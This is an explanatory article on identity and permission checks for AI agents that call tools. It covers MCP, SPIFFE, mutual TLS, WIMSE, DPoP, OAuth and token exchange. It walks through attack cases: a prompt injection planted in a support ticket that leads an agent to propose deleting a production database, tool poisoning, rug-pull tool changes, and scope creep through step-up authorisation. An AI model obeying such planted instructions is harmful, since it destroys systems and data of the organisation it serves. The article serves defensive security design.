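# Identity and permission checks on the tools and services that AI systems act through

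## What is checked when an AI system acts on another system

A computer system uses identity and permission checks to establish who or what is making a request and whether to allow it. Operating systems, databases and web services have had these checks for decades, but AI agents present a new difficulty. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is an ordinary function that the program can call, for example to query a database, change a file, deploy code or send a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

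In most older software, programmers specified which calls a program would make, so an administrator could work out in advance what permissions it needed. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent assembles its steps while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with what it has just read. Nobody can list the calls ahead of time, so much of the checking has to happen call by call.

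### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose an engineer at a company asks an operations agent to restart the staging service described in ticket 4182. Staging is a copy of the company's system where engineers test changes. Production is the live system that customers use.

The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol by which AI applications find and call tools. The protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three parts. The host is the AI application that the engineer types into. The server, or tool server, is a program that offers functions. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server.

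1. The host asks each tool server for its list of tools. Every entry has a name, usually a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool takes. The host gives these entries to the model together with the engineer's message.
2. The model produces a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool, `read_ticket`, and an argument, 4182. Nothing outside the model has happened yet.
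3. The host picks this text out of the model's output, finds the client connected to the right tool server, and sends the call.
4. The tool server runs its own code, which fetches the ticket from the company's ticket system and returns the text.
5. The host adds the ticket to the conversation and runs the model again. This time the model proposes `restart_service` with the name of the staging service, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

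A model proposes tool calls, and other software executes them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise describes the application executing the code. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic's own servers run the call, and the customer's application is usually notified only after the call has finished. The application can switch such a tool off, but it normally cannot block an individual call.

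Software can stop a request at the point where one program hands it to the next, which security engineers call an enforcement point. The host application can also limit what the model can propose. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, a refund function can take no arguments if the application supplies the order number. This advice is meant to reduce the model's work, but it also has a security benefit. If the host supplied the word "staging" in every restart request, no model output could restart anything in production.

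Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, while Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires tool servers to validate their inputs and have proper access controls. *Tools* also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but this is a "should" rather than a "must", so a host that never asks for approval can still conform to the protocol.

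### Who asks, who chooses and who holds the key

A principal is an entity to which a system grants permissions, and therefore, as Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, put it in 1975, "the unit of accountability". Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals around an agent in five layers:

- the human user, here the engineer;
- the operating organisation, here the company, which picks the model and the tools, sets policy and hands out credentials;
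- the agent that interprets the request and plans the work;
- any sub-agents to which it passes parts of the job, such as one that only reads logs;
- the tool server, together with the system behind it.

The layers can conflict. A company may forbid something a user asks for, or connect an agent to tools that a particular user has no right to use.

The engineer asked for the restart, and the model chose the tool and its arguments. The key that opens the company's deployment system belongs to neither of them. Suppose an administrator put it in the tool server's configuration months ago. The deployment system receives a valid key and a command, but it cannot tell from these which engineer wanted the restart, or whether any engineer did. Surapani and colleagues treat this separation as the root of the authorisation problem, because the credential a request carries no longer shows whose authority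 is in use.

"The agent" can mean several things, which *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates: the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configured deployment of the model, with its instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy of that deployment) and the delegated identity (what somebody has authorised it to do for them). An operations agent and a customer-service chatbot can run on the same model but should have quite different permissions. One agent configuration can also run as thousands of workloads at once. A certificate can prove which workload is calling but, as the paper notes, doesn't guarantee what that workload will do next.

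### The basic terms

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that requester may perform the requested action. People often confuse the two, but a system can authenticate an agent correctly and still authorise it wrongly, because an agent with a genuine token may have no authority for the action it requests. Most of the remaining terms describe how a program carries proof of identity or permission from one place to another.

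| Term | Meaning | In the restart request |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A secret, key, certificate or token that a program presents to prove identity or permission | The key in the tool server's configuration |
| Token | A piece of data that an issuing service hands to a program as evidence of a permission, usually for a limited time | A one-hour pass for the deployment system |
| Bearer token | A token that works for anyone who holds it | A thief who copies the pass can restart services too |
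| Scope | The named set of permissions that a token carries | "Restart services in staging" |
| Audience | The one service for which the issuer made the token, and which alone should accept it | The deployment system accepts the pass; the ticket system should refuse it |
| Delegation | One principal giving another the authority to act for it | The engineer lets the agent do the restart |
| Attenuation | Narrowing authority each time a principal passes it on, so that it can shrink but never grow | The log-reading sub-agent gets permission to read logs and nothing else |

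MCP recommends OAuth, a common web standard, for obtaining tokens. MCP also lets a tool server show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. Hiding a tool is a useful precaution but a weak substitute for checking permission. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the list of tools an agent can call from authorisation, which determines which calls it is allowed to make. They also distinguish a grant, in which a user gives an agent part of their authority for a task, from an approval, in which a person confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant.

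Least privilege is the long-accepted principle that every program and user should have only the permissions that the task needs. It is hard to apply to agents because the permissions a task needs depend on the plan, which the agent chooses. Fixing a stuck staging service might require a restart, a new deployment or a database repair, each of which needs different permissions. An agent that is only allowed to restart the service will sometimes fail, but one with permissions for all three will usually have more than it needs.

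### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* named the danger of lending authority to a program that takes requests from others. It recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, was in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the billing records.

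One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the billing information was lost.

No component malfunctioned. Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to keep the list of names up to date indefinitely. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which one a given write relied on. Tymshare's first remedy was a new command for switching between the two authorities, but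 some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user hands over a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name, and so cannot choose the billing file without a ticket for it. Under current Model Context Protocol guidance, a server that authenticates its callers should treat an identifier returned by a tool, such as a shopping basket number, as a name rather than a ticket. The server should check the caller's authorisation each time the identifier comes back.

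An agent is a deputy of the same kind, and prompt injection is the usual way to confuse it. Prompt injection is text in the data an AI system reads that the model treats as instructions. In the ticket 4182 example, someone outside the company, who has never had an account on any of these systems and can only file tickets through a public support form, has added a paragraph saying to delete the production database before any restart, to clear a lock. The host fetches the ticket and places it in the model's input alongside the engineer's request. If the model then proposes `delete_database`, the host passes the call on, the tool server presents its valid key, and the database is deleted.

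Current models do not reliably protect against malicious instructions in the text they read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that the various defences try to add one. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. Prompt injection may never have so complete a remedy, according to the warning quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

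The agent needs the ticket to find out which service to restart, so discarding everything in it would not work either. Zhou and Zhang propose a better rule, under which a document can supply facts that influence a decision without having the authority to approve anything. This rule is difficult to enforce in software when both the facts and the planted command arrive as ordinary sentences.

Hardy's case was easier than the agent's in one respect, because the compiler's programmers knew what each write was for and could attach the right authority to it. With an agent, the model has to infer the purpose from the text it is given. If the engineer is senior enough to delete production databases by hand, a system that traced the call back to the engineer and checked the engineer's own permissions would allow the deletion.

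Audit logs can be misleading after a confused-deputy attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued with other governments' cyber agencies, includes a scenario of this kind. According to TechInformed, the action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs may look legitimate.

### The questions a boundary has to answer

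A sound boundary between an agent and the systems it acts on has to settle six separate questions.

1. **Is this the real agent?** The tool server needs proof that the call comes from the company's operations agent and not from another program on the network. An MCP message normally includes the client's name and version, but the sender fills these in, and they are there for debugging and compatibility.
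2. **Is this the real tool?** The model sees a tool's description and its results, never its code. In MCP a tool's name need only be unique within one server, and two servers may even announce themselves under the same name.
3. **For whom does the agent act?** A request that arrives with the tool server's key and nothing else leaves this open.
4. **May that person do this?** The engineer may restart staging services. A contractor who types the same sentence perhaps may not.
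5. **May this agent do this?** The company can let senior engineers delete production databases by hand and still withhold that power from every agent.
6. **May it happen now, with these arguments?** Restarting staging and restarting production can be the same tool with one word changed. Timing counts too, because an action can wait in a queue until after somebody has withdrawn the approval for it.

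A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. In the planted ticket example, the agent and the tool are both genuine, the agent is working for the engineer, and the engineer has the right to delete the database. The answer to each of the first four questions is therefore yes, and only checks on the last two can stop the deletion.

A specification establishes what a system would guarantee if its builders followed it. A controlled experiment shows whether a particular check stops a particular attack under known conditions. Measurements of deployed systems show how many operators have such checks. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen, and sometimes show the resulting harm, but give little indication of how often it happens.

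## How agents and tools prove who they are

When the operations agent sends a `restart_service` call, the tool server needs evidence that the call comes from that agent, and the agent needs evidence that it has reached the company's own tool server. Engineers had solved much of this problem for ordinary software before AI agents existed. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies an agent as a workload, like any other running software, and builds its identity from existing standards.

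### Static keys

An API key is a long string that a service issues once and then accepts from any program that presents it. One example is the key that an administrator put in the tool server's configuration months ago. The deployment system checks only that the string it receives matches the one on file. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that such a key does not prove identity, because anyone with access to it can call the service. The post adds that these keys usually give access to everything the service offers, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

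Many users give an agent their own password. The service then cannot tell the agent from the person, which matters most in finance and health care, where an organisation may later have to prove who did what.

A credential with a shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use it. Someone who copies a 90-day key on the day it is issued can use it for 12,960 times as long as a token that expires after 10 minutes. Even if the company notices the theft and cancels the key after three days, the thief has had 432 times as long as the token would have allowed. The difference is greatest for forgotten copies, such as those in backups or old logs, where a key may be useful to a thief for weeks but almost every ten-minute token will have expired.

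This arithmetic measures time and is a poor guide to damage, since deleting a database takes seconds. A thief who controls the machine can keep collecting new tokens as they arrive. A ten-minute token needs replacing 144 times a day, which is practical only if software does it.

### Identity from the platform: SPIFFE

A program that renews its tokens automatically must prove its identity to the service that issues them. If it uses a stored password, it still depends on a long-lived secret. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, avoids this by using information from the platform. The cloud provider has a record of the machines it runs, and each machine's operating system tracks its processes, so a program can obtain an identity without starting with a secret.

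A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://company.example/ops-agent`. Here, `company.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems under one set of security rules. The identity document that carries this name is either a signed token or an ordinary X.509 certificate, the kind websites use.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, a widely used implementation, issues these documents. A central server signs them, and a helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", though no AI is involved.) The operations agent would get its document as follows.

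1. **Registration.** An administrator records the agent's identifier on the server, together with the properties a program must have to receive it. The record might require a particular account on Kubernetes, a common system for running software containers across many machines.
2. **Attesting the machine.** The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it supplies an identity document from Amazon, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. Elsewhere the proof can be a key in a security chip, a Kubernetes token, or a single-use code that someone enters during installation.
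3. **Signing.** The server gives the helper its own certificate and the registration records for that machine. The helper requests certificates for the workloads in those records, and the server signs them.
4. **Attesting the workload.** The operations agent asks the helper for its identity over a local connection and presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's properties, such as its user ID, file path or Kubernetes account.
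5. **Delivery.** The helper compares those properties with the registration records and returns the certificate that matches.
6. **Renewal.** Software replaces the document before it expires. Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, gives SPIRE's default lifetimes as one hour for a certificate and five minutes for a token.

An identity is only as reliable as the evidence used in the attestation steps. Software attestation relies on information from the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can obtain any identity registered for that machine. Hardware attestation uses evidence from a security chip or from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the operating system cannot read. *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) specifies how identical copies of a program inside such environments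 can obtain credentials. Kasselman and colleagues let the operator choose the attestation method, and suggest that risky deployments may want several independent signals before issuing credentials.

A more ordinary weakness is a registration record that is too loose. If it accepts any process under a certain user ID, every such process receives the agent's certificate. This matters especially for AI agents because many run code that the model has just written. If that code runs in the same container as the agent, it may meet the same conditions and get the same identity.

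### Mutual TLS, and where it stops

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Normally only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides do:

1. The tool server sends its certificate, and the agent checks the signature against the public keys of the trust domain named in it.
2. The agent compares the name in the certificate with the name it expected.
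3. The agent sends its own certificate, and the tool server makes the same checks.
4. Each side signs part of the exchange with its private key, which never crosses the network. A copied certificate is therefore useless without the key.

If one side has no keys on file for the other's trust domain, SPIFFE requires it to treat the other as untrusted.

Developers can easily leave out the check that the name in a certificate matches the program they expect. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026) warn in *WIMSE Workload Credentials* that a valid certificate from the right trust domain shows that a program belongs to the company but not which program it is. An agent that accepts any company certificate could send its restart command, and perhaps a token with it, to an unrelated company server that has been compromised.

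Mutual TLS also covers only one connection. Large companies usually place gateways, proxies and load balancers between their services, and these often end one TLS connection and open another. The tool server then sees the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) forbids the receiving program to assume that the two identities are the same unless a protocol or an explicit policy establishes that they are.

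### What WIMSE adds

WIMSE is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its main addition is an identity token that still works after a request passes through a gateway. SPIFFE's original signed token is a bearer token, so any gateway that handles it could copy and reuse it. The WIMSE token contains the workload's name, an expiry time and a public key, and the sender must prove it holds the matching private key.

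It can do this in two ways. It can send a small signed proof that names the intended recipient and includes an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes). Or it can sign the web request itself, covering the method, the path and a hash of the content. If the request is signed, a compromised gateway cannot change "staging" to "production" without invalidating the signature.

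Campbell and colleagues recommend lifetimes of hours for the token and minutes for the proof. The example token in their specification lasts one hour. Their design doesn't rely on cancelling tokens early, so a thief who gets both the token and the private key can impersonate the workload until the token expires, even if the workload has been shut down.

WIMSE also requires each receiver to have a preconfigured list of which issuers and keys are valid for which trust domain. Without this list, a tool server could read the issuer's address from the token and fetch that issuer's public key to check the signature. An attacker could then set up their own issuer and sign a token in the operations agent's name.

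This work is unfinished. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, a list of the group's documents from June 2026, shows seven active drafts. According to notes from the IETF meeting in July, the credentials document was in its last round of comments within the group, but the October 30 version was still a draft. The certificate half is already widely used because it is compatible with SPIFFE's certificates. The token half is much newer, and Campbell and colleagues list SPIFFE's implementation as a beta and two others as alphas.

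The group has also adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, which a new draft replaced in September 2026. At the July meeting, one participant objected that the proposal's premise conflated definitions, and another doubted that all agents are workloads, asking whether a program that has only a client name and a secret counts as one. The distinction matters because attestation needs a platform that can inspect the program, and a company cannot inspect an agent that runs on an outside vendor's machines.

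### DPoP

Services outside the company usually expect an OAuth access token, which records what someone has allowed the agent to do. Most of these are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds a copy can use. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth, makes a token sender-constrained, meaning that only the program that requested it can use it.

The program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The program then attaches a new signed proof to every request it makes with the token. The proof contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

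Someone who finds the token in a log or crash report can't use it, because they can't sign a new proof without the private key. A dishonest service that receives the token and a proof can't present them to a different service, because the proof contains the first service's address. NIST expects DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft, for people as well as for software. DPoP does not protect against an attacker who has stolen the private key or can make the program sign requests.

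A DPoP proof also does not cover the content of the request. An MCP server that works over the web normally receives all its calls at one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the content, so the proof does not distinguish a call to `read_ticket` from a call to `delete_database`. A compromised gateway between the agent and the tool server could replace one call with the other before passing it on. The WIMSE request signature would let the server detect the change.

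A DPoP private key doesn't identify the program that created it. To get a token, many programs still identify themselves to the issuer with a static secret. IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026) would let them present their SPIFFE documents instead.

### Accounts, and what an identity should name

An organisation can give each agent an identity without installing SPIFFE by using Kubernetes service accounts, which are accounts for programs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a separate service account for every agent and every class of tool server, with short-lived tokens that each name a single intended recipient. Containers that run model-written code should receive no account token, so that the code can't use the agent's identity.

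The large cloud providers can exchange such an account for short-lived cloud credentials, through Amazon's EKS Pod Identity, Microsoft's Entra Workload ID and Google's Workload Identity Federation for GKE. The configuration file then no longer needs a static cloud key, and the cloud's audit log records which agent acted. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes similar arrangements across container and cloud platforms as existing industry practice. Separate accounts also allow rules that apply only to agents. An example policy from Podala Narasimha stops any account in the agents' group from deleting a running service, even if human operators are allowed to.

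It is less clear what the account or identifier should stand for. Salowey and colleagues let it name a service, a workload or one running instance, and require the receiver to interpret it as the issuing organisation intended. For an AI agent, it could also stand for the model version or the task.

| What the identifier names | What it makes easier | What it leaves difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The program, "ops-agent" | One permission rule covers every copy | Telling the copies apart in a log |
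| One running instance | Finding the copy that sent a bad command | Writing permission rules for names that may exist for less than a second |
| The model version | Reviewing permissions when the model changes | Verifying that the named model is really the one in use |
| The task, "restart for ticket 4182" | Limiting access to one job | Following one agent's behaviour over many jobs |

Most permission rules will need to use the program's name, because an administrator has to write them before the instances exist. Investigators also need to know which instance acted. The unique number in a token may not identify the instance, because SPIFFE allows two instances on the same machine to receive tokens with the same number. A company can record the instance in a separate field of the credential or in the log entry and keep the identifier stable.

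The model version is the hardest to prove. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described. If a company uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the company's own platform can attest only the program that calls the model and the model name in that program's settings. A new model version may behave differently with the same permissions, so a sensible precaution is to treat a change of model like a change of code and review the agent's permissions before the new version gets a certificate.

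An agent's task changes too often to serve as its identity, and fits better in a short-lived token that the agent obtains for one job. Salowey and colleagues do require one distinction of this kind. A receiver must be able to tell whether an agent is acting on someone's behalf or on its own initiative, for example through separate identities or scopes.

At the July IETF meeting, one speaker described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. A listener asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. They can if they all run inside one process, because they can all use the key that the process holds. Giving each sub-agent its own identity then requires running each one as a separate workload, which costs more.

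### Look-alike tools and changed definitions

A certificate can show that the agent has reached the company's tool server, but it can't show that a tool works as described. Many MCP servers have no certificates because the host starts them as programs on the same machine, so a server's identity depends on which package somebody installed.

Developers go by names and descriptions when they install a tool, and so do models when they choose among tools. An attacker can exploit this with a look-alike, such as a package whose name differs from a well-known one by a single letter. The description can also contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack known as tool poisoning. Podala Narasimha cites demonstrations against widely used MCP applications.

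A tool can also change after someone has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. Suppose the engineer approves `read_ticket`, described as "returns the text of a ticket". A month later, the server keeps the name but sends a new description containing an instruction for the model to copy the contents of a password file into the tool's `notes` argument. If the host records approvals only by tool name, it will treat the old approval as still valid.

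Signed and versioned tool definitions are a remedy for this. The best-known design is the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed for MCP in 2025. The tool's provider signs a definition that includes the name, description, arguments and version number. The host checks the signature when it first finds the tool, and stores the version that the user approves. If the definition changes later, the provider must issue a new version, and the host asks the user to approve it. A look-alike tool fails the check unless its maker has the real provider's private key.

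A signature on a tool's definition doesn't cover the tool's code, which may be where the harm is. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites the case of postmark-mcp, a package whose publisher added code to steal email after 15 clean releases. Such an update doesn't require a new definition, and the publisher could have signed every release correctly. A company can protect itself better by recording the hash of the exact package it reviewed and refusing to run any other. This delays security fixes as well as attacks, because somebody has to review each update. It also doesn't protect a company that uses a tool server on someone else's machine, because the operator can replace the code without the company seeing any change.

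### Registries

A registry is a catalogue that connects a name to facts a program can check. In a tool registry, each entry typically holds a tool server's name and version, its publisher, the place to download it and a hash of the package. The registry can require publishers to prove that they control a web domain or code-hosting account before they use the name of that domain or account. The host looks up the entry, downloads the package and checks that its hash matches the one in the entry.

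A public registry of this kind makes impersonation harder, but anyone can still publish a harmful tool under their own name. Companies can run a stricter private registry that lists only the servers and versions they have reviewed. Podala Narasimha's design treats all descriptions from servers outside an approved registry as untrusted.

Agent registries record which agents exist, who is responsible for each and what each may obtain. SPIRE's registration records already serve part of this purpose, because SPIRE gives no identity to a program without a matching record. Agents from different organisations also need a way to find one another. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a signed description of itself. The signature lets a reader detect tampering, but it doesn't verify the publisher's claims. Otsuka and colleagues point out that A2A leaves decisions about identity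 and authorisation to other protocols.

Administrators also have to keep the registry current. Deleting an agent's entry stops it from getting new credentials, but its existing ones work until they expire. One-hour certificates stop working within about an hour, while an API key that the agent received separately may keep working for months.

### A genuine agent that has been misled

Suppose the company has adopted all of these measures. SPIRE attested the operations agent 20 minutes ago, the agent and the tool server have checked each other's certificates, and every tool definition has a valid signature. The model then reads ticket 4182, which contains the planted paragraph, and proposes a call to `delete_database`. The host signs the request with the agent's real private key, and every identity check succeeds.

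The certificate correctly shows which program sent the command, but not whether the engineer or a stranger's support ticket prompted it. Attestation doesn't catch the problem either, because the planted text changed the model's input, not the program. Kodathala goes further than most designs by having users sign each message they send to an agent, but concedes that signing alone doesn't constrain an injected instruction that runs under the signed-in user's authority.

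Strong identity still limits what the attacker can steal. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to credentials, so that planted text cannot trick it into revealing them. In a June 2026 message to the WIMSE mailing list, Bu argued for separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses the credential, so that the part using the credential can enforce a narrower policy even when the planning part has been misled. With either arrangement, the person who planted the paragraph can misuse the operations agent only through the calls it is able to make, and can't steal a key to use elsewhere. If the agent's account has no permission to delete databases, the deletion fails even if the ticket misleads the agent into attempting it.

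## How permission is granted to an agent and passed along

A certificate identifies the calling program but doesn't give it permission to do anything. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth to grant permission when an agent connects to a tool server over the web. The user signs in to a separate service and agrees to a set of permissions, and that service issues a token that the agent's host presents with every call. MCP's *Authorization* sets out the procedure in the revision of 28 July 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation in that revision and notes that none is a new concept, since OAuth systems have dealt with the same problems for years.

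### From refusal to token

Three programs take part. The client, a component of the host application, needs access. The tool server checks tokens but doesn't issue them. The authorisation server signs users in and issues the tokens, and it may be the identity provider that a company's employees already use to sign in.

Suppose the engineer connects the operations agent to the company's deployment tool server for the first time.

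1. **Refusal.** The client sends a request without a token. The tool server replies with the web status code 401, which means that the caller needs authorisation. The reply can include the address of a metadata document and the scopes that the request requires.
2. **Discovery.** The client downloads the document, which lists at least one authorisation server that the tool server trusts, and then downloads that authorisation server's own metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to confirm that the issuer name in this metadata is identical to the one it used to find it. The client must reject a document from `attacker.example` that gives `honest.example` as its issuer.
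3. **Registration.** The client needs an identifier that the authorisation server accepts. It uses one from an earlier registration if it has one. Otherwise the identifier can be a web address where the client's developer publishes the client's name and the addresses that may receive replies.
4. **Consent with PKCE.** PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) ties the end of a sign-in to its beginning. The client generates a random secret, keeps it, and opens the engineer's browser at the authorisation server with a hash of the secret in the request. The request also includes a `resource` parameter, which is the address of the deployment tool server. The engineer signs in and approves the access.
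5. **Issuer validation.** The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code and, preferably, its own issuer name. The client compares this name, character for character, with the one it recorded during discovery, and stops if they differ.
6. **Token.** The client sends the code, the original secret and the `resource` parameter to the authorisation server, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the earlier hash. If they match, it issues an access token with the deployment tool server as its audience.
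7. **Audience check.** The client repeats its first request, this time with the token. The tool server checks that the token is valid, hasn't expired and has this server as its audience. It answers 401 if any of these checks fails, and 403 if the token is good but its scopes don't cover the request.

PKCE protects against a thief who intercepts the code, because the code is useless without the secret. It doesn't stop a mix-up attack, in which an attacker runs one of the many authorisation servers a client uses and tricks the client into sending it a code from an honest server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the client would send the secret along with the code. Issuer validation prevents this attack only if the honest server sends its name with the code, which MCP recommends but doesn't yet require. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it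 does, the client goes ahead without the check.

Registration does not always prove which program is asking for permission. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) favours the published document for clients and servers that have never dealt with each other, and deprecates an older method in which clients registered automatically. The document proves that somebody controls a web domain. But many desktop clients receive the code at a local address on the user's own computer, and the authorisation server can't tell which program is listening there. A malicious program can point to a well-known client's document, and the engineer will see that client's name on the consent page.

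### Why a token should work at only one server

Suppose the company's ticket server and deployment server trust the same authorisation server, and neither checks the audience of a token. An attacker who takes over the ticket server can collect the tokens that agents send to it and present them to the deployment server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls this audience confusion and describes it as the most common exploit in production.

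Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token issued for another service. The client must always send the `resource` parameter, but some authorisation servers don't support it and may issue a token without a specific audience. The tool server must then verify in another way that it is the intended recipient, or reject the token.

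A tool server also must not forward its callers' tokens. The deployment tool server has to obtain a separate token for the deployment system behind it. If it forwarded the agent's token instead, the deployment system's logs could show the request as coming from the wrong source, and limits on the number or content of requests might fail, because they often depend on knowing which program is calling. If the tool server forwarded tokens without checking them, anyone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay for extracting data.

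Consent can produce a confused deputy. Some tool servers act as proxies for an outside service and use one fixed client identifier with it for all their callers. Once the engineer approves the proxy, the outside service may set a browser cookie and skip its consent page from then on. An attacker can register a new client with the proxy and send the engineer a link. When the engineer clicks it, the outside service skips the consent page because of the cookie, and the proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. MCP requires such a proxy to get each user's consent for each client separately.

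### Optional checks and growing permissions

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a tool server that accepts every call can still conform to the protocol. The authorisation flow doesn't apply to local servers, which communicate with the host through standard input and output (STDIO). These servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Such a credential can be a static API key with no audience or expiry date.

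Even a server that follows the whole flow asks the user for consent only when it needs a new grant. Dissanayaka points out that an agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured.

A client can also gain permissions after it receives its first token. Under MCP, clients should start with few scopes and request more when a call needs them, a procedure called step-up authorisation. The tool server returns a 403 error that lists the missing scope, and the client requests a new token from the authorisation server. Under the July 2026 revision, that request should include both the scopes the client has asked for before and the ones it now needs.

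This rule fixes a fault that Soormally describes in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. In a test with the official TypeScript example client, the client had permission to read employee records and tried to change one, so the server asked for the write scope. The client requested only that scope and received a token that could write but no longer read. Its next read failed, it swapped the scopes back, and the browser kept opening consent pages in an endless loop. Under the Model Context Protocol specification of the time, servers were expected to prevent this by listing the scopes a client already had. Soormally argued that a server should list only the scopes the operation needs and leave the client to keep track of the rest, and the July revision divides the work this way.

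The MCP flow has a step for adding scopes but none for removing them, which fits poorly with least privilege. Suppose the operations agent starts the morning with permission to read tickets, then adds permission to read logs, to restart staging, and finally to restart production for one urgent repair. When it reads a ticket that afternoon, its token still carries all four scopes, though it needs only one. If the ticket contains a planted instruction to restart production, the token will allow the restart.

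An authorisation server may issue fewer scopes than a client requests, and a careful host could keep a separate token for each task and discard it when the task ends, but MCP doesn't require either. At the start of a connection, if the tool server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client should request every scope the server advertises, which is a small set only if the operator has kept the list short.

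Step-up also lets planted text trigger requests for new permissions. Suppose the paragraph in ticket 4182 leads the model to propose `delete_database`. The tool server refuses because the token lacks the scope. Under the specification, a client acting for a user should then ask that user, here the engineer, to grant it. If the engineer approves without reading the consent page, the database could be deleted.

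### Impersonation and delegation

The deployment tool server needs a new token for the deployment system, but if it uses its own account, the request no longer identifies the engineer. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, addresses this problem. It distinguishes two kinds of token a program can receive when acting for someone else.

With impersonation, the agent's token contains only the engineer's identity, so the deployment system can't distinguish the agent from the engineer. The token may still have a narrow scope or expire quickly. With delegation, the token contains both identities, so the system can identify the agent as acting for the engineer.

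An agent that signs in with a person's shared password impersonates that person without any limits. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) relays members' reports of private equity firms whose AI assistants sign in to email and document systems as partners, and of insurers whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. These are anecdotes, with no indication of how common the practice is.

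Kubernetes has "impersonation headers", which let an agent make a request under a user's permissions. Podala Narasimha recommends them because the audit log records both the agent's identity and the user's. Despite their name, the headers therefore give an investigator the main benefit of delegation.

### A token exchange, worked through

At 14:00 the engineer has a token that is good for one hour on the company's agent platform. The operations agent needs to restart staging through the deployment tool server. The host sends the authorisation server an exchange request with these parts:

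- the subject token, which is the engineer's token and shows for whom the agent acts;
- the actor token, which identifies the operations agent;
- the target, which is the deployment tool server;
- the scope, `staging:restart`.

The authorisation server authenticates the program that sent the request, validates both tokens and applies its policy. The engineer's token may contain a `may_act` field that lists who is allowed to act for the engineer. If these checks pass, the server issues a new token.

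| Field | Engineer's token | New token |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | engineer@company.example | engineer@company.example |
| Acting party (`act`) | None | ops-agent |
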